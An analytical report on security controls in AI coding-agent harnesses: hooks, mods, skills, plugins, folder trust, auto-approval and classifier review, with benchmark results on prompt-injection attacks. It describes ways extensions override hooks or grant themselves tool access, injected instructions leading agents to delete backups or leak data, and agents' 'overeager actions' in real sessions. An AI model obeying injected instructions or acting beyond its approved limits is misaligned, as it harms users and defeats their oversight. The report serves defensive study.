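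Letta's *Mods* describes a similar feature in Letta Code, another agent program. Mods are "trusted local code" that runs inside the Letta Code process. They can give the model new tools, which Letta says can run shell commands and use "anything the process can reach". Letta recommends that users ask the agent to write mods for them, so the agent can end up writing code that later runs inside its own harness. The user may be the only person who reviews that code.

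Function hooks can also make poor guards. Many of them together can be slow because they run one inside another, while command hooks for the same event run in parallel. In a community test on a single Windows computer, eight command hooks that each did 300 milliseconds of work took 640 milliseconds, and eight equivalent function hooks took 2,427. Twenty-five simple function hooks added only about 5 milliseconds. In the preview, a function hook that failed was skipped, and the only record was a line in a debugging file. A failed guard would have let the action continue, as most failed command hooks do.

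The nesting also changes which decision applies when hooks conflict. A denial overrides an approval among command hooks. In the preview, the outermost function hook's decision was final, so an outer hook's approval could override an inner hook's denial. Administrators could place their plugins in the outermost position.

Mods can also sometimes override the older hooks. Anthropic says that a mod can approve a call that a `PreToolUse` hook blocked if the computer has no organization-managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. A session that runs on an API key does not count as using such a login, even if one is stored on the computer. In planning mode, the mod can approve a blocked call only if the call is read-only. Anthropic's documentation lists other cases in which a mod's approval does not override the user's rules and hooks. Still, an individual developer's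 hook that blocks deletions in every permission mode may not block them once a mod is installed.

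## Extensions that arrive as files: plugins, tool servers, skills and custom commands

Many hooks in a session come from someone other than the user. A colleague may have committed them to the project, or a plugin may have included them. Tool servers, skills and custom commands spread the same way. Because all of these are set up through files, opening a project or installing a package can change which programs the harness starts and which actions it lets the model take without asking the user.

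Some extensions bring a program that runs, often outside the sandbox. Others bring a permission, a rule that lets the model use a tool without asking the user. A permission runs nothing by itself, but it removes a check on the model's later use of that tool. A control can block one without blocking the other. For instance, Claude Code's folder trust holds back a project's hooks but not the permissions in the project's skills.

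The table shows what each type can bring in Claude Code.

| Extension | What it is | Programs it may bring | Permissions it may bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | A separate program that offers tools to the agent | The server itself, if it runs locally | None; the user's rules decide whether the model may call its tools |
| Skill | A folder of instructions for a kind of task | Scripts, hooks, and shell commands that run as the skill loads | A list of pre-approved tools |
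| Custom command | One file of instructions that the user runs by name | Hooks, and shell commands that run as the command loads | A list of pre-approved tools |
| Plugin | An installable package | All of the above, plus extra programs for the agent's shell | Whatever its skills and commands pre-approve |

### Tool servers

A tool server gives the agent abilities that the harness lacks, such as searching a company's issue tracker or querying a database. Most servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for the messages between harness and server. Some servers run remotely. The harness starts a local server from a command in a settings file, and the server then runs as an ordinary native process on the user's computer.

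Suppose a project lists a local server for its test database. The harness starts the server along with the session. When the model later calls the server's query tool, the harness checks the call against the user's permission rules. If the call passes, the harness sends the query to the server, which opens the database connection and returns the rows.

The permission check covers only the tool's name and the arguments the model supplied, not what the server's code does with them or what the server does between calls. The server also runs in sessions where the model never uses it and, like a command hook, has the user's full access.

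A remote server cannot open the user's files directly, but it receives whatever the model puts into a call and can act on any account the user has connected to it.

Users are mostly responsible for vetting tool servers. Anthropic checks servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not security-audit any of them. It encourages users to write their own servers or choose providers they trust.

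### Skills and custom commands

A skill is a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file. The model normally sees only a short description of each skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. The harness adds the full instructions to the conversation when the skill becomes relevant or the user types its name after a slash.

Custom commands are an older format that Claude Code has merged into skills. A command file and a skill named `deploy` both create the same `/deploy` command, and command files accept nearly all the settings that skills do.

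Claude Code's skills can do more than give the model instructions. A skill that contained only instructions would have no special access, because the model would read them and make tool calls, and the harness would check each call as usual.

One setting, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the model may use without asking the user for confirmation. In Anthropic's example, a skill for saving work pre-approves three git commands. The approval starts when someone invokes the skill and ends when the user sends the next message. Despite its name, the setting does not limit the model to the listed tools. Every other tool remains available under the usual rules, and a separate setting removes tools. The user's own rules that forbid a call or require confirmation still override the skill's list.

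A skill can also contain shell commands. The harness runs them while the skill loads, before the model sees it, and puts their output into the skill's text. In Anthropic's example, a skill that summarizes the user's recent changes runs `git diff HEAD` to list them, so the model doesn't have to fetch the list itself.

The harness checks these commands against the permission rules but never asks the user about them. Outside auto mode, a command runs only if the rules already allow it; otherwise, the whole skill fails to load. In auto mode, the harness usually loads the skill even if the rules don't already allow the command, and tells the model to run the command, which then goes through auto mode's normal checks. These restrictions alone would be stricter than those on an ordinary tool call, but the skill's own list of pre-approved tools counts as permission, so one file can supply both a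 command and the rule that allows it.

The commands go through the same shell tool that the model uses, so the sandbox probably confines them too when it is on. A skill can also declare hooks, but command hooks run outside the sandbox. The harness registers a skill's hooks when someone invokes the skill and keeps them active for the rest of the session, while the skill's pre-approvals end after one turn.

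Many skills also include scripts. In another of Anthropic's examples, a skill draws charts with a script in its own folder, and the skill's `allowed-tools` line approves that script with any arguments. The rule identifies the script by its location, so if somebody edits the script, the new version also runs without a prompt.

A project's skills can also replace existing commands of the same name. A project skill called `code-review` replaces the `/code-review` command that comes with Claude Code, and in a local terminal session a project skill can replace a built-in command such as `/usage`. If a project has a skill called `verify`, Claude Code by default tells the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Teams will find this convenient, but it means a user can trigger a project's instructions without knowing that the project has any skills.

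Anthropic is more careful with skills that Claude Code downloads from the user's online account. In a session on the user's computer, the harness passes the shell commands in these skills to the model as plain text instead of running them. In a cloud session the commands run normally, because the session is inside an isolated container. By default, the harness does not block commands in a skill from a repository that the user has just copied from the internet, although a stranger may have written it. Users and organizations can turn off load-time commands for project skills.

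Skills follow an open standard called Agent Skills, so other products read them too. The standard includes the list of pre-approved tools but not hooks or commands that run at load time. Anthropic added the load-time commands, which don't work in its web chat. The same folder can therefore do more in one product than in another, so a reviewer has to know which harness will load it.

### Plugins

A plugin bundles extensions into one package. Anthropic's example plugin contains a skill, a second agent that the main one can delegate to, hooks and a tool server. Anthropic also lets plugins include executable programs, which the agent's shell can run by name.

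The parts of a plugin start at different times. A skill's full instructions load only when they are needed. The hooks run whenever their events occur, and the tool server runs during every session where the plugin is enabled. A user who installs a plugin for one skill therefore also gets its hooks and tool server, even in sessions unrelated to that skill. Disabling the plugin stops all of this without uninstalling it.

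Most plugins come from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch them. Anthropic runs official and community marketplaces, and anyone else can publish one. Claude Code accepts Anthropic's marketplace names only from Anthropic's own GitHub repositories, so a stranger can't set up a catalogue under the official name. Users can therefore tell who runs the catalogue, but the rule doesn't limit what a plugin can do. Anthropic says that a plugin from any of these sources can run code with the user's privileges.

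Plugins can also spread through a project. A repository's shared settings can enable a plugin for everyone working on the project, although each person still has to install it. More directly, a project can include a plugin manifest, a small file that describes the package, in one of its skill folders. Once the user has trusted the project, Claude Code can load that folder as a plugin with its own hooks and tool servers.

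### Risky patterns in published skills

How much this matters depends partly on what people publish. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two large marketplaces and analyzed 31,132 of them. Their tool scanned code with fixed rules and used a language model to judge the purpose of the flagged text.

The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. The most common kinds could leak data (13.3%) or give a skill more access than it should have (11.8%). They also found that 5.2% of the skills had severe patterns, which they considered a strong sign of malicious intent. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with executable scripts as for instruction-only skills.

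The tool's precision was 86.7%, so roughly one flag in eight was wrong, and its recall was 82.5%, so it missed more than a sixth of the real problems. If those rates hold for whole skills across the full sample, the errors would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27%.

"Vulnerability" is used broadly here, however. A skill that deploys software may have a good reason to read a login token and contact a server, and a scanner can only estimate whether it does. The 5.2% figure is also an inference about intent from file contents, not a count of attacks on users. I would put more weight on the comparison between skills with and without scripts, since an error that affected both groups equally would distort it less.

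### Folder trust

Developers often open code they haven't read, and a copied repository can arrive with hooks, tool servers and settings already in place. Harnesses address this risk with folder trust. The first time a user opens a folder, the harness prompts them to decide whether to trust it, and activates the project's extensions only if they agree. That one approval covers all the extension files, including some the user may never have looked at.

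Claude Code requires this step the first time a user runs it in a codebase and for new tool servers. Until the user grants trust, an interactive session does not run hooks from the project's settings or load plugins from its skill folders. Claude Code saves the answer for each project, except in the user's home directory, where trust lasts only for the current session.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a more detailed trust prompt that is off by default. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that once the user turns it on, the agent scans a new folder before asking whether to trust it. The prompt then lists the custom commands, tool servers, hooks and skills the agent found, along with any project settings that would override the user's own. It also flags settings that look dangerous, such as those that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. Users can decide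 much better with this list than with a bare question about trust.

If the user declines the trust prompt, Gemini CLI runs in a restricted mode. It ignores the project's settings and environment files and does not connect to tool servers. It does not load any custom commands, not even the user's own, and it asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval elsewhere. Google's list of disabled features does not mention skills by name, although the prompt shows them.

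| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Folder trust by default | On in interactive sessions | Off |
| Inactive before trust | Hooks in project settings, new tool servers, plugins in project skill folders | Project settings and environment files, all tool servers, all custom commands, automatic tool approval |
| Not subject to trust | Pre-approved tools in project skills | Built-in tools, with a prompt for each call |
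| Active after trust | The project's hooks and skill-folder plugins, and tool servers the user has approved | The project's full configuration |
| Non-interactive sessions | No trust check | Stops with an error unless the user bypasses the check |

Gemini CLI also lets the user trust a parent folder and everything inside it. This saves time for people who keep all their own projects in one folder. But if they later copy a stranger's repository into that folder, Gemini CLI will trust it from the start and won't show a prompt listing its contents.

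The two products differ most in sessions with nobody at the keyboard. Developers run agents this way in scripts and automated pipelines, for example to review each proposed change to a project, and nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. Claude Code skips the trust check in these sessions and in effect treats the folder as trusted. If folder trust is on, Gemini CLI refuses to run in an untrusted folder unless the user bypasses the check with a flag or an environment variable. Folder trust is off by default, however, so Gemini CLI users who haven't turned it on get no check either.

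Claude Code skills can pre-approve tools, which creates a separate gap. Anthropic states that folder trust does not control these approvals, and that they apply even in a non-interactive session in a folder the user has never trusted. It warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review the skills' lists of approved tools before running Claude Code in a repository. A pipeline does not show the trust prompt that gives interactive users a reason to check, so somebody has to review the lists before setting up the pipeline.

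### Nothing runs or grants rights before trust

Joshi proposes the stricter rule that nothing a folder's files declare should run or grant permissions until the user trusts that folder. Joshi says it should apply to every harness with skills, hooks or tool servers.

Three further requirements go with it:

- An extension can grant rights only if it comes from a folder that belongs to the person or the harness. The harness has to work out the folder's real location, because a shortcut inside a trusted folder can lead somewhere else.
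- These grants count only while a person is present to answer questions.
- If the harness imports settings from another tool, rules in them that allow a command never let it run without asking.

Joshi marks the main rule and the requirements on folders and imported settings as tested. The requirement that a person be present is marked only as "believed", which can mean reasoned but not fully tested. "Tested" means only that a check passed in Crewroom, the harness that Joshi built, and Joshi had no second person to rate the results. The rule is best read as a well-specified design target that one harness appears to meet.

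Claude Code's documented behavior falls short of that target in two ways. Tool pre-approvals in a project's skills take effect even if the user hasn't trusted the project, which breaks the main rule. They also take effect in non-interactive sessions, when nobody is present. Gemini CLI comes closer when folder trust is on, because in an untrusted folder it ignores the project's settings and always prompts before using tools.

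Joshi prefers to honor grants only from the person's own folders, built-in extensions and installed plugins. The repository's hooks and tool servers stay off until the person trusts the folder, and imported permissions stay off until the person confirms them. Joshi acknowledges that skills shared through a project then need approval for each tool, which removes much of the convenience that pre-approval was meant to provide. Two alternatives are simple to build, but accepting every extension's grants lets any repository give itself rights, and ignoring other tools' settings entirely discards their prohibitions along with their permissions.

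An update can also change a folder's code after a person has trusted it. Joshi's preferred design therefore ties trust in a hook to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches, and the harness can ask the person again.

Deciding which files to hash is difficult. A hook's configuration usually contains only a line naming the script to run. If the hash covers only the configuration, someone can change the script without changing the hash. Joshi lists this gap as open and notes that scripts named by a trusted hook have no protection against later edits. A similar problem arises if a tool server's command changes and the harness keeps the old approval.

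Including the script in the hash would catch direct edits, but users would be prompted again after every change, even a typo fix. The hash would still miss changes to libraries the script loads, other files it reads or code it downloads when it runs. Users therefore still have to trust whoever maintains the code, because the hash only shows that some of the files are unchanged.

### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

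Developers usually publish plugins through Git, which identifies each saved version of a project, or commit, by a hash that depends on all the files in it. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit. The pin covers the plugin's scripts as well as the configuration that names them, so it should close the gap in Joshi's design for everything in the plugin's repository.

In September 2026, the security company Air Security published a flaw in this mechanism under the name Plugin4Shell. Pinning is meant to ensure that an agent installs exactly the version somebody reviewed, but four coding agents did not check that the code they installed was that version.

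Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products, Microsoft had shipped no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the researchers' account with the vendors' pages on September 27 and found the same patch status.

| Product | Status on September 27, 2026 | What the vendor's public record shows |
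|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Release notes from June 16 that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google moved consumer users to another product, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Users of Claude Code and Codex need only the version in the table or a later one. Air Security told the vendors about the flaw in June, but according to Digital Matters, none of the four vendors had published an advisory by September 18, and the flaw had no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An organization that relies on that catalogue to decide what to patch could easily have missed the flaw.

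For agents without a fix, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to, because only someone who controls a plugin's repository can exploit the flaw. That person might be the original author, a new owner, or someone who stole a maintainer's login. In all three cases, the people who run the marketplace that lists the plugin can be honest.

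## Tools that run without asking

A skill that pre-approves three git commands is a small example of auto-approval, and users can turn on much broader kinds themselves. Some kinds remove only the approval prompt, while others also remove a limit on what the agent can do. OpenAI's Codex controls these separately. Its sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and its approval policy sets when the agent must ask. If a command runs inside a sandbox without a prompt, the user loses a chance to object, but the command still can't write outside the permitted folders.

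### Five kinds of auto-approval

The narrowest kind of auto-approval is a rule for one command. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test)` lets the model run a project's tests without a prompt. If the sandbox is on, the tests still run inside it, but the rule would also approve retrying them outside the sandbox.

Many users write much wider rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice". It's unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. OpenAI also found that "a sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python".

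A permission mode can approve a whole class of actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode lets the model edit files in the project folder and run common file commands there without asking, including commands that delete files. It still prompts the user before writing to protected places such as the `.git` folder and most of Claude Code's own settings. The mode suits people who would rather review the finished changes than approve each edit. `dontAsk` mode shows no prompts, but it blocks every call that would have needed one, so it gives the model no extra permissions.

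A harness can also approve a command automatically because it will run in a sandbox. Anthropic calls this auto-allow mode, and it is the default once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox. Codex's `on-request` policy is similar. OpenAI says Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. With auto-allow in Claude Code's Manual mode, a sandboxed shell command can change a project file without a prompt, even though the editing tool needs approval to change the same file.

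Auto-allow relies on the sandbox to limit both file and network access. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but auto-allow stays on by default. Commands can then write anywhere the user's account can, without a prompt. Anthropic warns that a command could use this to widen its own access the next time something runs. A project's settings can't turn off the file limits, so a stranger's repository can't create this combination by itself.

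The fourth kind lets a second model decide, and the fifth skips the prompts altogether. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode also allows writes to the protected places and lets sandboxed commands reach any host the user hasn't blocked, unless a stricter network setting is on. It still prompts in a few cases, such as before deleting the home folder or when the user has explicitly required a prompt. Anthropic tells users to run this mode only in a container or another isolated environment, but 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode. In Codex, only full access removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

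| Kind | Example | What replaces the user's answer | Does a limit go too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for one command | Claude Code's `Bash(npm test)` | A rule written in advance | Only if the command is retried outside the sandbox |
| Mode for a class of actions | Claude Code's `acceptEdits` | The type of action and its location | No |
| Approval because a command is sandboxed | Claude Code's auto-allow, Codex's `on-request` | The sandbox | No, unless the user has turned off the file limits |
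| Approval by a second model | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review | The second model's judgment | Only if the second model approves an exit from the sandbox |
| No prompts | Claude Code's `bypassPermissions`, Codex's full access | Nothing, with a few exceptions | Yes |

The last column applies only if a limit was already in place. If Claude Code's sandbox is off, the approval prompt may be the only control on a shell command.

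### Approval by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness applies the user's rules first. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits in the project folder. Everything else goes to a classifier, which blocks actions such as force pushes, production deployments and running downloaded code. According to Anthropic, organizations can configure the classifier with the repositories and domains they trust, so that it allows routine internal work.

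Auto mode can add a check as well as remove one. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. So if a user had allowed every Python command, those commands get more review in auto mode than in Manual mode.

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the model's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Text in a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although it can still influence the model. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It looks for these limits in the conversation each time, so one may stop applying if the harness removes it when shortening a long session. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

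If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a non-interactive session, there is usually nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the model continues.

Codex's Auto-review has the narrower job of reviewing eligible requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI says a second agent does this review, while the main agent's sandbox stays the same. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual approval mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. For its own staff, OpenAI combines Auto-review with a mandatory sandbox. A wrong approval in Codex lets one action out of the sandbox, whereas in Claude Code with the sandbox off, the classifier may be the last check before a command runs with the user's full access.

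Anthropic's best evidence for the classifier is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a real developer would have to be far more careful than the testers to match the classifier.

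Harder attacks got through more often at first. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the classifier improved on those too.

In a third test, attack success depended heavily on the main model. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, even in `bypassPermissions` mode, so auto mode's classifier had few successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for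 the whole drop. Anthropic commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### HarnessSecurity-Bench

All these figures come from vendors or from tests that a vendor commissioned. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, provide an outside comparison, published in October. They first rated 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, on ten mechanisms:

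- auto-approval
- network isolation
- command allowlists
- command denylists
- tool-server permissions
- prompt injection filters
- path restrictions
- read-only modes
- audit logs
- folder trust

Three language models and two researchers independently rated each of the 400 combinations, using documentation and any source code they had. They confirmed that the product had the mechanism in 205 cases and lacked it in 83. The other 112 remained unknown, including 53% of the ratings for closed-source products. Customers will often be unable to compare those products from public evidence.

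Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on. Auto-approval is off by default in 26 of the 30 products that have it, which is the cautious setting. The raters put Claude Code in that group, but Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Read-only modes are also off by default in 30 of 31 products, but there it means that users start without the protection.

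The researchers then ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, covering every mechanism except audit logs. They wrote or adapted 23 tasks, each with an honest request from the user, such as repairing a job scheduler. The surrounding material, such as documentation, tool descriptions or database records, presented harmful actions as routine steps, but the agent could always complete the request without them. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2, and each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times in fresh containers.

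Programs outside the agent's environment scored each trial from its results, including changed files, database contents and data received by test servers. They didn't rely on the agent's own account, because an agent can say it refuses and still make the forbidden call. The scheduler task has nine checks for the requested work and five for harm, such as deleted recovery snapshots. Task completion is the share of work checks that passed across all trials, so a rate of 77% doesn't mean that agents finished 77% of the tasks. Attack success is the share of harm checks that found harm.

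### What auto-approval changed

Zhu and colleagues found that auto-approval, which lets the harness skip permission requests, raised task completion from 77.1% to 95.4% and attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. With auto-approval off, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the requests.

| Product | Task completion, off to on | Attack success, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95.4% to 96.2% | 81.7% to 96.7% |
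| Claude Code | 94.6% to 93.8% | 43.3% to 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 94.6% to 96.9% | 3.3% to 100% |
| gptme | 66.9% to 97.7% | 45.0% to 100% |
| Qwen Code | 50.0% to 94.6% | 0% to 90.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 60.8% to 93.1% | 1.7% to 86.7% |

Almost all of the gain in completion came from gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Codex and Gemini CLI gained very little, and Claude Code lost slightly. Gemini CLI stands out because the reviewer stopped nearly every attack while letting nearly all the legitimate work through. Turning on auto-approval removed that protection and raised completion by only 2.3 percentage points.

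The same reviewer did much worse in Qwen Code, where it stopped every attack but task completion fell to half. The products probably differ in which actions they send for approval and in how well the agent recovers from a refusal. In Codex, most attacks succeeded even with the reviewer. One possible reason is that Codex requests approval mainly when an action would cross the sandbox boundary, so few of the harmful actions may have reached the reviewer.

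The experiment's most important limit is that a model stood in for the human approver, so the results compare one particular reviewer with no reviewer. If people were as inattentive to approval prompts as Anthropic's testers, attack success with auto-approval off could be well above 29.2%, and turning it on would make less difference. A developer who knows the project might catch more attacks than the model did.

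The researchers also put an attack in every task, so the 95.6% figure describes what happened when harmful instructions were present. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Only two tasks tested auto-approval, and the scheduler task supplied five of the six harm checks, so the average depends heavily on one scenario.

All the trials used one base model. The near-zero results for Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test suggest that other models could produce very different rates, although that test used a different kind of attack. Claude Code's auto mode supports only certain Claude models, so the Claude Code trials probably skipped the prompts entirely and provide little evidence about Anthropic's classifier.

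### What the restrictions changed

The other eight mechanisms restrict the agent or screen what it reads. The table compares results with each one off and on, for products the researchers could test both ways.

| Mechanism | Products | Attack success, off to on | Task completion, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% to 1.3% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
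| Tool-server permissions | 6 | 82.2% to 54.2% | 73.3% to 73.9% |
| Folder trust | 5 | 75.3% to 40.3% | 100% to 80.0% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
| Prompt injection filter | 1 | 26.7% to 23.3% | 85.0% to 83.1% |

Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms. The denylist, for example, started from a much lower attack success rate than the allowlist.

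An allowlist can limit what an agent may run, or it can just reduce how often the agent asks for approval. In a typical setup for these trials, the agent could run only the commands on the list. An allow rule in Claude Code's Manual mode just lets matching actions run without asking, and the user can still approve anything else. Claude Code's nearest equivalent to a restrictive list is `dontAsk` mode with a short list of exact rules, which Anthropic suggests for automated pipelines.

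Restrictive lists reduced task completion only slightly, but how well they protected against attacks varied widely between agents. Attack success fell to 18.3% in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code, but only to 80.0% in Codex and 95.0% in gptme. An agent can sometimes use an allowed program to take an action that the user meant to forbid.

Tool-server permissions had a similar weakness, because they can keep the model away from tools it doesn't need but can't ensure that it uses necessary ones well. In two of the three tasks, they stopped every attack in five products and all but one kind of attack in gptme. The third task hid false claims in business records, which the agent read through a legitimate database tool. With permissions in place, the attack success rate in this task stayed at 100% in Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot and rose from 90% to 100% in Claude Code.

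Folder trust reduced overall task completion by a fifth, entirely because Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials with an untrusted folder. It completed no tasks, and no attacks succeeded against it. The other four products still completed every task, and the attack success rate against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. In one task, the attack was in the project's written instructions, and it succeeded every time in those four products even when the folder was untrusted. The model may still read and follow text in an untrusted project.

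Path restrictions cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. Codex enforces its restriction through its operating-system sandbox. In Claude Code, the restriction may have covered the file tools but not the shell.

A restriction can also improve an agent's work. With the denylist off, some agents copied a signing key into the report they were writing, which made the report fail its checks. Turning the denylist on prevented this, and completion rose. gptme's prompt injection filter, the only one the researchers could test both on and off, looks for explicit signs of injection in tool output. It made little difference to attacks written as ordinary workflow steps.

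Network isolation nearly eliminated successful attacks, but completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 work checks that agents no longer passed, 161 required the network. In one task, the agent had to install a package from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker's server. Claude Code's network limits blocked both the installation and the data transfer. Attack success on that task fell from 100% to zero, and completion fell from 96% to 76%. In the trial that the researchers examined closely, the repaired code still passed all four local checks.

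## Why vendors ship these exceptions

Vendors give five main reasons for letting code or actions past an agent's limits. Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, and constant approval prompts wear people down. Teams want certain rules to run every time, organizations want to connect the agent to their own systems, and outside developers want to build on the product. These are good reasons to allow some access beyond the sandbox, but they don't necessarily justify giving an extension access to everything the user's account can reach.

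### Tools that don't work in a sandbox

The usual examples of incompatible tools are Docker and Watchman, which watches folders for changed files. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the manual for another command-line agent, lists both as incompatible with the agent's sandbox, along with Podman, an alternative to Docker. The agent runs all three outside it by default. Snowflake also cites incompatibility as the reason it lets its agent ask to run a command on the host.

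The likely cause is that Docker and Watchman both pass their work to a background service already running on the computer. If the sandbox blocks the connection to that service, the command fails. If it allows the connection, the service does the work outside the sandbox, where the limits don't apply.

Other failures are harder to trace to the sandbox. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide to running Claude Code in a sandbox, warns that an overly strict one "breaks legitimate workflows in ways that look like unrelated bugs". For example, a developer may see an error about the program that holds their login keys, or about a network address already in use. A developer who doesn't suspect the sandbox could spend a long time looking elsewhere for the cause.

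Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, began with almost no exceptions and gained some later. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it was allowed to let a command out. Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security.

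Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on, and some needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. The first two reasons concern the work of maintaining servers inside the virtual machine, and only the third concerns something those servers could not do.

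### Approval fatigue

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each one. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of prompts, and it says the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a plan invites disagreement in a way that a shell command doesn't. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as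 a whole. The experiment with paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands, is stronger evidence of fatigue than these usage figures.

Anthropic's first remedy was the sandbox. *Claude code sandboxing* (2026), a guide from the software company TrueFoundry, dates the sandbox's release to October 2025 and says that permission prompts fell 84% in internal testing. Anthropic reports the same figure without giving the number of sessions or the kind of work involved. Prompts fell because commands inside the sandbox didn't need approval. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

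Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Many users turned off permission prompts instead of using a sandbox, and Anthropic built auto mode mainly for them.

In an early test, Anthropic gave the auto mode classifier 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. The classifier let about nine (17%) through. Anthropic wrote that it was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The fatigue argument is therefore strongest for users who have already stopped checking.

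Anthropic also gives productivity as a reason. At business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Part of that difference may reflect which developers chose the mode. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* also found that auto-approval raised task completion, though successful attacks rose much more.

### Fixed rules, company systems and outside developers

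Anthropic calls the reliability of hooks "deterministic control". When a conversation grows too long, the harness summarizes it and may lose important details, so in one of Anthropic's examples, a hook adds the project's main conventions back after every summary. Another hook records each change to the agent's settings, which a company may need for compliance.

Anthropic also recommends using hooks to "integrate Claude Code with your existing tools". For example, a company could have every developer's agent report its tool calls to a shared audit service. Anthropic advises teams to put shared hooks, tool servers and plugins in the project's settings, and recommends centrally managed settings for compliance requirements that nobody should be able to override.

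Isolation can also interfere with a company's own security systems. Corporate security teams that evaluated Cowork found that their endpoint detection software, which watches computers for signs of an attack, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Outside developers want to add features that the vendor never planned. Anthropic presents plugins as a way to share extensions across projects. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *SemaClaw*, where they argue that lasting collaboration between people and agents "demands open, trustworthy and extensible harness infrastructure". Their open-source agent framework can be extended with tool servers, subagents, skills and hooks.

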